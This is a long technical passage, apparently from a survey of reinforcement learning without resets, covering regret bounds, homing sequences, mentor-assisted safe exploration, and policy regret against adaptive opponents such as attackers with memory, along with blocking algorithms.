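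The first algorithm to match the lower bound, EBF (2019), had to know the span in advance, and nobody knew how to run it efficiently. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, solved both problems with PMEVI-DT, but its guarantee reaches the optimal rate only after an extremely long run. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, made the required run much shorter with FOCUS. The table uses their formulas for an environment with ten states, ten actions and a span of 20, ignoring constants and logarithms.

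| Algorithm | Must know the span? | Efficient to run? | Steps before the optimal rate applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBF | yes | no | about 10¹⁹ |
| PMEVI-DT | no | yes | about 10⁷³ |
| FOCUS | no | yes | about 4 million |
| FOCUS, told the span | yes | yes | about 200,000 |

Some of the difference between the last two rows is unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues prove that, without advance knowledge, the part of the regret that doesn't grow with √T must grow at least as fast as the square of the span, whereas with that knowledge it grows only in proportion to the span. They also show that regret stays nearly constant when the next state is never random, because each transition then has to be observed only once.

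The constants remain unsettled. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) raises the constant in the lower bound from 0.015 to 0.02 for moderately large environments, and to 0.0291 when there are at least a hundred states and a hundred actions and the diameter and run length are larger still. It gives no numerical constant for an upper bound.

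Learning without resets therefore reduces long-run performance surprisingly little, provided that the environment has few states, its rules don't change, and the agent can recover from mistakes. Most of the loss occurs early in the run.

### Homing sequences

UCRL2 assumes that the learner always sees which state it is in. A learner that sees only a signal, such as a light or an error message, may not know which state it is in, and without a reset it has no fixed starting point to return to. Two decades before UCRL2, computer scientists solved a version of this problem for machines with finitely many states and no randomness.

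Picture a robot in a ring of four rooms. Room 4 has a lit lamp and the others are dark. The robot can move one room clockwise or anticlockwise, and it sees only whether its current room is lit. No fixed list of moves can serve as a reset, because two robots that start in different rooms and make the same moves always end in different rooms. But two clockwise steps tell the robot where it has ended up:

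| Starting room | What the robot sees | Final room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dark, dark, dark | 3 |
| 2 | dark, dark, lit | 4 |
| 3 | dark, lit, dark | 1 |
| 4 | lit, dark, dark | 2 |

A list of inputs with this property is a *homing sequence*. The outputs must identify the final state, but not necessarily the starting one. In machines where several states lead to the same next state, two starting states can produce the same outputs if they also end in the same state. Every finite machine has a homing sequence, and *Inferring Automata and its Application to Compositional Verification* (Easwaran, 2005) explains why a length of about the square of the number of states is always enough.

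*Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences* (Rivest and Schapire, 1989) used this idea in the first provably effective algorithms for learning an unknown machine without a reset. The robot takes its two clockwise steps, notes what it saw, and then runs an experiment, such as going anticlockwise twice and looking. Whenever it sees dark, dark, lit, it is in the same room as the last time it saw that pattern, although it has no map yet. It keeps a separate notebook for each pattern and writes the result of the experiment there. Every experiment in a notebook therefore starts from the same room, as if somebody had carried the robot back. A ring of four rooms needs at most four notebooks.

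The robot doesn't know a homing sequence at first, but it can build one by finding contradictions in its observations. It starts with an empty sequence, so its only pattern is what it currently sees. After "dark", one clockwise step sometimes leads to a lit room and sometimes to a dark one. In a machine without randomness, the same experiment from the same state can't give two results, so "dark" must cover more than one room. The robot adds the clockwise step to its sequence and starts its notebooks again. It then finds that another clockwise step after "dark, dark" also leads sometimes to a lit room and sometimes to a dark one, so it adds a second step, which completes the sequence. A machine with n states needs at most n − 1 such additions.

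This procedure may still miss something that no experiment has tested, so Rivest and Schapire assume a teacher. When a notebook is complete enough to yield a map, the learner proposes the map, and the teacher either accepts it or supplies a list of inputs on which it gives the wrong output. With short counterexamples, Easwaran puts the total at about n⁶ log(n/δ) actions, so doubling the number of states multiplies the number of actions by about 64. The machine must also allow travel from any state to any other, because otherwise the learner can get stuck permanently in one part. This is the finite-diameter condition applied to machines without randomness.

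Homing is still used in *Active Inference of Extended Finite State Machine Models with Registers and Guards* (2026), which applies it to machines that also store values, such as a drinks dispenser that records the coins inserted. Whenever the method loses track of the current state, it homes again.

If an opponent can change the machine, the same pattern no longer guarantees the same state. If the opponent moves the lamp from room 4 to room 2, a robot that sees dark, dark, lit is now in room 2, but its notebook still describes room 4. At the next contradiction, the robot lengthens its homing sequence, even though the sequence was not at fault. The limit of n − 1 additions assumes that the machine stays the same, so an opponent that keeps changing it can make the robot start over indefinitely.

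### Random walks instead of a teacher

It is a strong assumption that a teacher already knows the machine. The algorithm in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997) needs no such teacher if a random walk quickly visits all of the machine's states. The *cover time* is the shortest walk length that, from any starting state, visits every state with probability at least one half. For the four rooms, it is five steps if the robot chooses each direction with equal probability.

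Their algorithm adds two safeguards to Rivest and Schapire's. Before each run of its candidate homing sequence, the learner takes a random number of random steps, up to the cover time C. It also repeats every experiment 2C ln(4n/δ) times for each pattern (58 times with four rooms and δ = 0.05) and treats any disagreement among the results as a contradiction.

The random steps matter because a learner with a fixed routine might always reach an ambiguous pattern from the same state, see consistent results and never notice the ambiguity. After a random walk, it has a chance of at least 1/(2C) of being in any particular state, so the repeats almost certainly start from both of the states that the pattern fails to distinguish. The learner also chooses its experiments by a random walk long enough to visit every state, which replaces the teacher's counterexamples. With probability at least 1 − δ,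 it ends up with a map that predicts every output from its current position onwards, and the time it needs is polynomial in C. Ron and Rubinfeld extend the result to a learner that misreads each output with some fixed probability below one half.

The learner must know an upper limit on the cover time in advance because of the combination lock, which also defeats learners that choose among policies. No quick test can distinguish a lock that outputs 0 until someone enters the right 40 digits from a machine that always outputs 0. If a wrong digit sends the user back to the beginning, the best route through the lock takes only about 40 steps, so its diameter is small. But a random walk would need about a trillion steps. UCRL2 could cope with the lock because it observes how many digits are right so far, but a learner that sees only zeros could not.

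Ron and Rubinfeld were partly motivated by repeated games against an opponent whose strategy is a finite machine, which the learner could map and then exploit. Their repeated experiments fail against an opponent that changes its rule, because the learner reads two different answers as evidence of two different states when they may come from one state before and after the change. An opponent could also behave like a simple machine during exploration and reveal a lock-like response later, which would violate the assumed limit on the cover time.

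### Asking for help

None of these methods can handle traps, because a learner that must try everything will eventually try the fatal action. Information about which actions are fatal has to come from somebody who already has it. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy proved a regret bound without assuming episodes or a trap-free environment. The learner may occasionally let an adviser act in its place.

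The adviser doesn't need to be very good. Kosoy's conditions are roughly that it never takes an action that leads into a trap, and that in every state it picks a best action with at least some small probability. The earlier defender, for example, could switch its check off, which is harmless in one world and causes a permanent breach in the other. Suppose the adviser never switches the check off in the hostile world, and does so with probability 0.1 each day in the harmless one. The defender lets the adviser decide for up to 44 days. If the adviser switches the check off, the defender knows that this is safe and leaves it off. If the adviser hasn't done so by then, the defender keeps the safe setting permanently.

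In the hostile world this plan loses nothing. In the harmless world there is about a 1% chance that the adviser never switches the check off in 44 days and the defender draws the wrong conclusion. Including that risk, the expected loss over 1,000 days is about 7, compared with the 240 that a defender without help must risk. The estimate of 7 excludes the cost of the adviser's time, which could be considerable if the adviser is a security expert.

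Kosoy's algorithm handles many possible environments in a similar way. It keeps a probability for each hypothesis about the environment, samples one, and follows the policy that would be best if it were true. A separate routine decides which actions to delegate. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must tune the algorithm in advance to the weight given to later rewards.

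In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat each decision's payoff as the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and judge the learner by the product of these payoffs. By this measure, 1,000 decisions that are each 99.9% safe leave only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. They prove that, in general, a learner either keeps asking a mentor for help at a steady rate forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

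Two further assumptions rule out this result. The mentor's policy must belong to a class simple enough to learn by ordinary online methods, and an action the mentor found safe in one situation must be about equally safe in similar ones. The learner can then act alone in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones. Its shortfall against the mentor and its rate of questions both approach zero as the run gets longer.

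The follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), which the three wrote with Juan Liévano-Karim, extends this to any MDP, including ones with traps. Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the length of the run. The mentor doesn't have to explain its choices or know the environment's rules. But the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a learner with a mediocre mentor may end up mediocre too. Kosoy's guarantee is relative to the best policy, but it requires the shorter list of hypotheses.

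Reusing a mentor's old advice is the weak step against an opponent that changes its rule. An action that was safe when the mentor chose it may later let in an attacker that has found a way around it, and the attacker has an incentive to make a new attack look like a situation in which the learner no longer asks for help. A mentor who has never seen the new attack can't help either, because that mentor no longer meets the condition of avoiding every trap.

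### Does continual learning need new foundations?

Another option is to hold learners to a weaker standard than matching the best possible policy. Zamir and colleagues also study *γ-regret*, which compares the learner at every step with the best policy from its current state. Guarantees for γ-regret don't require a finite diameter, partly because the standard is easier to meet. After a permanent breach, for example, a defender has a γ-regret of zero on every later day, because even the best policy would earn nothing from there.

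Bowling and Elelimy want a more thorough change for continual learning. They argue that four habits of the field hold it back: modelling environments as MDPs with convenient assumptions such as a finite diameter, aiming for a finished product such as an optimal policy, scoring that product by its expected total reward, and testing in episodes. The habits support one another, so replacing only one is difficult. They point out that nobody can return to an earlier state in the real world, so nobody can estimate an expected total by starting over many times. Continual learning is also meant never to end, but if a fixed optimal policy existed, a learner that found it could stop learning.

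In place of MDPs, they allow the next observation to depend on the entire history in any way. The learner's goal is to behave well in the situations it encounters, which they measure by *hindsight rationality*. For each systematic change to the learner's policy on a given list, such as always following one fixed policy, they consider at each step how much more the learner could expect to earn over the next H steps by making that change. The average of these gains over the run should approach zero for every change on the list.

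Bowling and Elelimy respond to three objections to this measure. The first is that it can't rank two learners, because each is judged on the situations its own actions led to, and they accept this as a fair criticism. The second is that a learner that had used the modified policy all along would have met different situations, and nobody can know which. They reply that this doesn't matter, because the measure covers only how much the learner would have gained from the modification in the situations it actually met. The third is that even those gains seem unknowable, since the learner never followed the modified policy. They answer that a learner with enough randomness in its choices can estimate them by giving more weight to the occasions when its actions happened to match the modified policy. This works better for short horizons than for long ones. For example, a defender that picks either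 check with equal probability matches a given fixed plan for 20 days only about once in a million tries.

The defender with the breach is a more serious problem. If it switches the check off on the first day and the attacker gets in, no modification would earn anything on any later day. The average gain from any modification therefore approaches zero, and the defender counts as hindsight rational even though its ordinary regret grows by 0.6 a day. The measure shows whether a learner is making good use of its present situation, which is sensible to want without resets, but it can't replace a guarantee against traps.

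Hindsight rationality handles a changing rule better than the algorithms above because it requires no assumptions about how the environment responds. Its comparison includes the opponent's reactions within the H steps, but not retaliation that comes later.

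## Impossibility results for learning against an opponent that reacts

A learner's performance is harder to measure against an opponent that reacts, because the opponent would have acted differently if the learner had followed a better policy. Policy regret accounts for this difference, while external regret ignores it, and the two measures can rank the same learners in opposite orders. For several broad classes of opponent, no learner can guarantee low policy regret.

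### External regret and policy regret

In Nguyen-Tang and Arora's notation, the learner follows a policy π_t in episode t, and the opponent replies with the policy f_t(π₁, …, π_t). V(π, g) is the learner's expected total reward in an episode when it follows π and the opponent follows g. Summed over all episodes t, the two kinds of regret are

external regret = max over π of Σ [V(π, f_t(π₁, …, π_t)) − V(π_t, f_t(π₁, …, π_t))],

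policy regret = max over π of Σ [V(π, f_t(π, …, π)) − V(π_t, f_t(π₁, …, π_t))].

External regret and policy regret differ only in which of the opponent's replies they use to evaluate the alternative policy π. External regret uses the opponent's replies to what the learner actually played, while policy regret uses the replies the opponent would have made if the learner had played π from the start.

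Each day is an episode for the defender, and the attacker responds to the previous day's check. The day after a strict check, a strict check earns the defender 0.6 and a lenient one earns 0.8. The day after a lenient check, a strict check earns 0.2 and a lenient one earns 0.3. The following comparison of three simple policies leaves out the first day.

| Defender's policy | Reward a day | External regret a day | Policy regret a day |
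|---|---|---|---|
| Always lenient | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Alternating | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Always strict | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

If a defender is always lenient, the attacker expects lenient checks. A strict check would then have earned only 0.2, so the defender has no external regret, although it earns half of what it could by always being strict. Always being strict is the best fixed policy, but its external regret is 0.2 a day, because on any one day a lenient check would have earned 0.8 against an attacker that expected a strict one, though the defender could have earned that 0.8 for only one day.

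Many algorithms are designed to make external regret small, so the problem affects how they behave as well as how they are scored. A lenient check earns 0.2 more than a strict one after a strict check and 0.1 more after a lenient one, so every strict check adds at least 0.1 to the defender's external regret. A defender whose external regret per day shrinks to zero must therefore almost stop making strict checks, and its reward falls towards 0.3 a day.

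External regret is still the right measure when the opponent is oblivious, because the opponent's moves don't depend on the learner's and so external and policy regret coincide. Liu and colleagues also point out that algorithms with low external regret are among the most efficient ways to compute equilibria. Policy regret includes some familiar goals as special cases. If the opponent always replies with whatever hurts the learner most, the best fixed policy is the learner's strategy in a Nash equilibrium. If the opponent maximizes its own reward instead, the benchmark is what the learner could earn by announcing a policy and sticking to it, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

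### The prisoner's dilemma

The defender's problem has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version Liu and colleagues use, both earn 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other player earns 0.

Two tit-for-tat players earn 60 each over 100 rounds, because each keeps copying the other's cooperative moves. Constant defection against those same cooperative moves would have earned 100, so each player has an external regret of 40. But a player who actually defected throughout against tit-for-tat would have earned 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other 99, for a total of 20.8.

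In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns at least 0.2 more per round than cooperating, whatever the other player does. A learner with low external regret must therefore defect in almost every round, and two such learners earn about 0.2 each per round. Two tit-for-tat players earn three times as much, but they do not have low external regret.

The same thing happens to a learner that chooses among several fixed strategies, as de Farias and Megiddo explained in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. In their example, the opponent waits for the learner to cooperate but eventually gives up. Constant defection scores highest against any fixed record of the opponent's moves, so the learner settles on it. The learner can't detect this mistake from its own records, and would find out only if someone later told it the opponent's strategy.

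### What stored experience leaves out

More data of the same kind can't correct this. Suppose the defender has been lenient for a year, except on twelve scattered days when it tried a strict check. Its records show that a lenient check earns 0.3 after a lenient one and 0.8 after a strict one, and that a strict check earns 0.2 after a lenient one. They don't show what a strict check earns after another strict one, because the defender never made two in a row.

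Two attackers could have produced exactly the same records and still differ in the missing entry. It is 0.6 for an attacker who becomes discouraged after repeated strict checks and 0.1 for one who gets used to them. The defender should always be strict against the first, but the best fixed policy against the second is to always be lenient. Training on the records a million times makes the three known entries more precise but leaves the fourth unknown.

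The records contain the opponent's reactions to the old policy, and the only sure way to learn its reaction to a new policy is to play that policy for long enough. In Arora's formulation, if an opponent has a memory of m episodes, its response settles once the learner has played the same policy m times in a row. If an attacker looks back 30 days, the defender has to play each candidate policy for about a month, so testing 50 candidates takes more than four years.

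Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that learning the opponent's full policy after each episode gives no general advantage for policy regret. In earlier work on Markov games, the same information made low external regret possible because the learner could evaluate any alternative against the revealed policy. A defender that knew the attacker's complete plan for every past day could calculate how each check would have done against those plans, but it still wouldn't know what the attacker would have planned after a month of strict checks.

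### An opponent that never forgets

If the opponent's memory is unlimited, even trying the new policy may not work, because it may already be too late to try it. Arora and colleagues gave a short proof of this in 2012 for simple repeated choices, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora extend it to Markov games.

Before the first day, the defender has no information about the attacker, so its first choice depends only on its own program. It has two checks to choose from, so it must open with one of them with probability at least one half. The attacker makes that check its trigger. If the defender opens with the trigger, every check earns 0.3 from the second day on, and if it opens with the other check, every check earns 0.6. The best fixed policy always uses the other check and earns 0.6 a day. With probability at least one half, the defender opens with the trigger and then earns 0.3 a day less than this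 policy, so its expected policy regret is at least 0.15 a day, or about 150 over a thousand days.

No algorithm can do better, since nothing the defender does after the first day affects its reward. For the same reason, its external regret from then on is zero. The attacker doesn't need to know the defender's program, because it can choose the trigger by tossing a coin and cause the same loss on average. Having more checks to choose from makes things worse for the defender. With ten, the attacker can punish every first choice except the one the defender is least likely to make, and the expected loss rises to at least 0.27 a day.

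This is the same trap as in the harmless and hostile worlds, except that it lies in the attacker's memory. A reset that also restored that memory would remove the trap. The defender would open with one check, notice on the second day that it was earning 0.3, restore the attacker to its original state and open with the other check. It would lose 0.3 in total, however long the run lasted.

Resetting the state between episodes is not enough to keep regret low if the opponent remembers earlier episodes. In Nguyen-Tang and Arora's model, every episode begins in the same state, yet regret still grows in proportion to the number of episodes. When the environment follows fixed rules, such resets are enough to keep regret growing with only the square root of that number.

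One reset is enough when there are two openings to try, but an opponent can require a longer sequence of moves. De Farias and Megiddo describe a game of matching pennies in which the opponent has a secret string of heads and tails. The opponent plays at random at first. If the learner's first moves match the string, the opponent then plays tails forever and the learner can win every round. Otherwise it keeps playing at random. With a string of 20 moves, the learner has one attempt and about a one in a million chance of matching it. A learner that could reset the opponent's memory would need about half a million resets on average to find the string.

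Limiting how far back the opponent looks is not enough to guarantee learning, because the opponent can store information in its own moves. Liu and colleagues prove this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent has two extra moves, M1 and M2, and plays one of them in the first round. In the second round, it copies the learner's first move if it played M1 and does the opposite if it played M2. From the third round on, it repeats its own previous move. It never looks back more than one round, yet the learner's first move determines what it plays for the rest of the game. The opponent knows which first move the learner favours, so it picks whichever of M1 and M2 makes it more likely to end up defecting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learner then falls short of the best strategy by at least 0.125 a round.

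The memory-bounded opponents of Nguyen-Tang and Arora cannot do this because they react only to the learner's recent policies and not to their own past moves. It is hard to tell from outside whether this limit applies to a real attacker. For example, if a criminal group changes its tools after every failed attempt, the change is itself a record of the failure, even if nobody in the group remembers it.

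### Changing rules and arbitrary rules

Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that even an opponent with no memory, which doesn't react to the learner at all, can be extremely hard to play against if its rule keeps changing.

Suppose an attacker has ten scripts and chooses one each morning without revealing which. The defender makes a series of decisions during the day, and the day ends before it can tell which script it faced. If the defender made only one decision a day, it could average the results of each choice over many days, and with k choices its regret over T days would grow only as √(kT). With many decisions a day, the number of policies is enormous, and the hidden script makes it hard to combine what the defender learned at one step with what it learned at another.

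The proof uses a problem from 2021, the latent MDP, in which each episode takes place in one of L environments, drawn at random and hidden from the learner. Finding a policy within ε of the best can take on the order of (SA/L)^L/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. An opponent with L policies can reproduce this problem by drawing one of them at random for each episode. The average loss over all sequences of draws is large, so at least one sequence causes a loss at least that large. An oblivious opponent can cause this loss by fixing that sequence before the game begins.

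With ten states, ten actions and ten scripts, (SA/L)^L is ten billion, so the learner can need billions of episodes before its average loss is small. The Markov game that imitates this problem has only 110 states. Wiping the opponent's memory would make no difference, because this opponent doesn't use any. The result also applies to external regret, since the two measures are equal for an oblivious opponent.

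The remaining lower bound covers an opponent that follows a fixed rule and reacts only to the learner's current policy. In the construction, only one policy wins, and the learner doesn't know which. The opponent replies to that policy with a move that gives the learner a reward of 1 at the last step, and to every other policy with a move that gives no reward. The game passes through the same states whatever either side does, so observing them doesn't help the learner find the winning policy.

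The construction relies on the fact that the opponent's replies to similar policies can be unrelated. Two policies that differ in a single decision may draw opposite replies, so an unsuccessful trial rules out only the policy tried, and the learner may have to try them all. With five states, five steps and two actions, there are 2²⁵ deterministic policies, or about 34 million, and the policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes until the learner has tried most of them. Resetting the opponent's memory does not help here, because the opponent reacts only to the current policy.

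Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested opponent has no reason to react so arbitrarily, since doing so doesn't increase its own reward. So their algorithms, whose policy regret grows only with √T, assume that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies. The argument seems right for most opponents, but it doesn't rule out sudden changes in behaviour. A burglar who needs nine minutes might break in if a guard comes round every ten minutes, but not if the guard comes round every eight.

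### The price of switching

The mildest reaction is probably a fixed penalty for switching actions. A company that replaces its fraud filter has to retrain staff and annoys some customers, however the fraudsters behave. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) studies a learner that repeatedly picks one of k actions, sees only the loss of the action it picked, and incurs an extra loss of 1 each time it switches. The opponent fixes all the other losses in advance. The paper proves that regret over T rounds must still grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, compared with √T when there is no switching penalty. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that means a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

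The construction makes all the losses rise and fall together, like a wave of fraud that hurts every filter equally. One action is better than the rest by a small constant gap, but the learner sees the loss of only one action at a time, so it can't easily tell whether a good week was due to the filter or to a lull in fraud. If the level of fraud were independent from day to day, the learner could use one filter for a long time, then the other, and compare the averages after a single switch. If each day's level depended on the day before, the learner could compare the filters only from the days on either side of a switch, but over a long run the losses would drift outside the range from 0 to 1.

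Dekel and colleagues use a pattern between these extremes, in which each day's level is the level of some earlier day plus fresh noise. Changing the last 1 in a day's binary number to a 0 gives the earlier day, so day 180 builds on day 176, which builds on day 160, then day 128 and finally the start. No day is more than about log₂ T steps from the start, which keeps the losses within range. Each switch helps the learner compare only about log₂ T pairs of days, so it learns little each time. To identify the better action, the learner needs about T^(2/3) switches, apart from logarithmic factors, and each switch adds 1 to its loss. If it switches less, it may stay with the worse action and lose about as much that way.

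Algorithms that do well without switching costs are especially vulnerable to an opponent with a memory, which can easily penalize frequent switching. If an algorithm's regret without switching costs is of order T^α over T rounds, some sequence of losses forces it to switch about T^(2(1−α)) times. EXP3, a standard algorithm whose regret grows with √T, can therefore be made to switch a number of times roughly proportional to T.

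The bound from Dekel and colleagues covers every class of opponents that includes switching costs, such as those with a memory of one round in the 2012 sense. Its constant is tiny, so it is more useful for describing how losses grow over long runs than for estimating their size in practice. For two actions and a million rounds, it guarantees a loss of only about 6.

The bound does not apply to a learner that sees the losses of all the actions after each round. Its regret grows as √T even with switching costs. A defender with a local simulator that included the attacker could get this feedback by replaying each day with the other check, provided that only the real days counted toward its regret.

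Until recently the best lower and upper bounds differed by a factor of log T. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, found the exact rate up to constants, which for long runs is k^(1/3)T^(2/3)/(log(T/k))^(2/3). This is slightly lower than the rate of the usual method, which keeps one action throughout each block of rounds. Gan shows that a learner gets more information from each switch if it compares the rounds just before and after the switch and gives the closest ones the most weight.

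### Learning to cooperate

These problems can arise even when the other agent isn't hostile. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) considers a learner that has to coordinate with a partner whose strategy it doesn't know. If the partner withdraws to a safe option for good after one mismatch, the learner's first move can permanently reduce its reward, as before. The paper therefore considers forgiving partners, meaning that if the learner commits to one strategy at any point, its long-run average reward from then on is the same whatever happened earlier. Its main result is that even this condition doesn't guarantee that the learner can learn to cooperate.

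The proof uses a game with N actions in which the learner earns 1 if it and its partner choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If the learner eventually commits to one action, the partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly committed. After that, it matches only the action the learner was least likely to choose. If the learner never stops exploring, the partner predicts how long it will stick with each action, plays at random for longer than that, and then begins to match. Every action would earn 1 a round if the learner stuck with it, but the learner nearly always switches too soon and sees only random play. Some algorithms decide at random whether to commit or keep exploring, and combining the two arguments covers them. With ten actions, every learner has some partner against which it earns at least about 0.32 less a round than the best fixed action would.

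Algorithms that test each strategy for longer and longer periods, including the one by de Farias and Megiddo, fail here because the partner's patience grows faster than the tests do. Resetting the partner's memory should prevent this, because the partner would start with the same finite patience each time, and a learner that kept doubling the length of its trials would eventually outlast it.

The partner in the proof knows the learner's program and gives up successful coordination to frustrate the learner, which a partner that shared the learner's goal would not do. When the learner can decide at random whether to commit, the partner may need a strategy that no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner can succeed against all computable partners that forgive.

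Still, slow reactions are common in ordinary learning rules. Fictitious play, one of the oldest, chooses its action based on how often its opponent has used each action since the start. If the opponent uses one action for 1,000 rounds and then switches to another, fictitious play may take another 1,000 rounds to change its reply. An attacker that studied a defender's whole history would react about as slowly, and a defender that tried a new policy for a month could wrongly conclude that it made no difference. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that the partner adapts only in ways that make sense given what it believes about the learner, but they give no algorithm for that case.

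### Other benchmarks

If no learner can achieve low policy regret against so many opponents, it may be the wrong goal. Loftin and Oliehoek define *open-ended regret*, which doesn't penalize irreversible mistakes. It compares the learner with what a fixed strategy could still earn after the worst possible past. A defender that opened with the trigger and now earns 0.3 a day has no open-ended regret, because no strategy could earn more from there. The partner that outwaits the learner still causes the same loss under this measure, because the past doesn't change what a fixed strategy can earn with a forgiving partner.

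Liu and colleagues instead make the comparison more demanding. Their *repeated policy regret* allows the alternative to be a strategy that reacts to the history of play. Two tit-for-tat players do well by this measure, because the most either could have gained is 0.4 in total, by defecting in the last round. But the alternative must be restricted. If it may change freely, it can call every coin toss correctly in hindsight, while any learner can be made to miss half of them. Requiring a single unchanging strategy isn't sufficient, because a strategy with perfect memory can count the rounds and do the same. Liu and colleagues therefore require the alternative to change slowly, and both it and the opponent to forget earlier rounds.

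Another proposal, from *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026), avoids the question of what the opponent would have done. When all the players in a game learn at once, the reply to a policy that nobody played depends on how every other player would have learned from events that never happened. The paper's *adaptive Markov coarse regret* changes only one action at a time. At each visit to a state, it measures how much the learner would have gained from a different action there if all players, including the learner, had then carried on with the policies they had at that moment. It finds the single action with the largest total gain over all visits to that state.

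The learner can estimate all of this from the policies in use. D'Andrea and Light prove that it is enough to estimate the long-run value of each action accurately and to keep external regret, measured with those values, low in each state. Two fairly ordinary learning algorithms do this. One plays in episodes and works in any game with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards. The other learns from one continuous run, and its guarantee also requires that players choosing at random could reach any state from any other. However, D'Andrea and Light know of no proof that such learners can keep regret low against changes of a whole policy in general games of this kind.

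How much of the opponent's reaction the measure ignores depends on what counts as the state. In a game with a single state, it reduces to external regret, and learners in the prisoner's dilemma defect. If the defender includes yesterday's check in the state, the measure accounts for the attacker's reaction. If the defender is always lenient, one strict check lowers today's reward by 0.1 and raises tomorrow's from 0.3 to 0.8, so the regret is positive and the defender has reason to change.

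But suppose the attacker backs off only after two strict checks in a row, and until then a strict check earns 0.2 and a lenient one earns 0.3. One strict check followed by a return to leniency lowers the total reward by 0.1 and has no later benefit. A defender that is always lenient therefore has no adaptive Markov coarse regret, even if the state includes the last two checks. Always being strict would still earn it twice as much.

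## Algorithms with guarantees against opponents that react

The impossibility results rely on opponents that never forget, keep changing their rule or react erratically. Many opponents are more limited. Some fix their behaviour in advance, some forget old rounds, and some respond similarly to similar policies. Algorithms with guarantees exist for all of these cases, but several need information that a real opponent is unlikely to provide, and a few would take far too long to run.

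### When only the rewards change

In an *adversarial Markov decision process*, an opponent picks a new reward function for every episode, while the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed. A haulage firm faces roughly this problem if it drives the same roads every day while its rivals' prices change what each delivery pays. The opponent is usually oblivious, so external regret and policy regret are the same.

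Because the movement rules are fixed, a policy's expected number of visits to each state is the same in every episode. Its expected total reward over the run is therefore the same as if every episode used the average of all the reward functions. This means the learner is looking for the best policy of a single ordinary MDP, whose rewards it learns only as the run goes on.

*Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) gives the tightest guarantee so far for a learner that doesn't know the movement rules but sees the full reward function after each episode. Apart from constants and logarithms, regret over T episodes grows as √(H³SAT), where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states added up over all steps, and A the number of actions. No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than H√(SAT),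 which is smaller by a factor of √H. With ten steps, 100 states, ten actions and a million episodes, the new formula gives a regret of one million, out of a possible reward of ten million. The two best earlier formulas give about 3.2 million and 32 million, and the lower limit is about 320,000.

The algorithm behind this result, VOPO, starts by choosing all actions with equal probability. After each episode, it computes the Q-values of its current policy under that episode's rewards, multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηQ), and rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. The step size η is small, so one unusual episode changes the policy little.

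Such gradual updates cause a loss that depends on how much the Q-values at each state vary between actions. The usual analysis weights this variance by how often the best fixed policy visits the state, which the learner can't control. VOPO adds a bonus of η times the variance to the value of each state. In the analysis, the bonus cancels the term that involves the best policy and leaves one that involves only the learner's own visits. The improvement arises because the variances along the learner's path add up to at most about H² per episode, whereas the cruder estimate is H³.

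VOPO is practical to compute because it needs only one backward pass through the states per episode when the movement rules are known. A learner that doesn't know the rules uses estimates of them. The designer sets η from the episode length and the number of episodes. Every episode must restart from the same state. A learner that sees only the rewards it collects, not the whole reward function, has a weaker guarantee of HS√(AT), which dates from 2020.

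Opponents in a Markov game usually influence the next state as well as the reward, and then averaging no longer works. Suppose a learner must pass two doors in a row, and both are open on odd days and locked on even days. A policy that tries both gets through on half of all days, but a learner that averages its records finds each door open half the time and calculates only a one-in-four chance of getting through both. The best policy may also have to remember earlier steps, because the first door reveals whether the second is open. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which policies that look only at the current state have an average loss of at least 0.4, while a policy that uses the earlier steps has zero loss.

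Wang and colleagues' algorithm therefore estimates how often a policy would produce each complete sequence of states and actions, rather than estimating the movement rules. It does this by giving more weight to episodes that the learner's own policy made unlikely. Its regret grows as √((SA)^H T), where S now counts the states at a single step, which they prove is the best possible rate. With ten steps, ten states per step and ten actions, this bound guarantees nothing until about 10¹⁸ episodes. Learning against an oblivious opponent is therefore easy when it changes only the rewards, but can be practically impossible when it also changes the transitions.

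### Blocking

Comparing actions by their average rewards can mislead if the opponent reacts. Suppose the defender alternates between its two checks and averages the results for each. It rates the lenient check at 0.8 and the strict one at 0.2, because every lenient day follows a strict day. But if the defender keeps using the same check, the lenient one earns only 0.3 a day and the strict one earns 0.6. The defender finds these values if it keeps each check for ten days at a time and ignores the first day of every block.

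Arora and colleagues (2012) turned this into a general method, usually called *blocking*, that works with any algorithm with low external regret. The algorithm picks an action at the start of each block of τ rounds, the learner repeats that action until the block ends, and the algorithm receives the block's average payoff as the payoff of a single round. This version keeps the misleading first rounds in the average, so the learner doesn't need to know m, the length of the opponent's memory. In the example, the averages over ten-day blocks would be 0.35 for lenient and 0.56 for strict, which still puts the checks in the right order.

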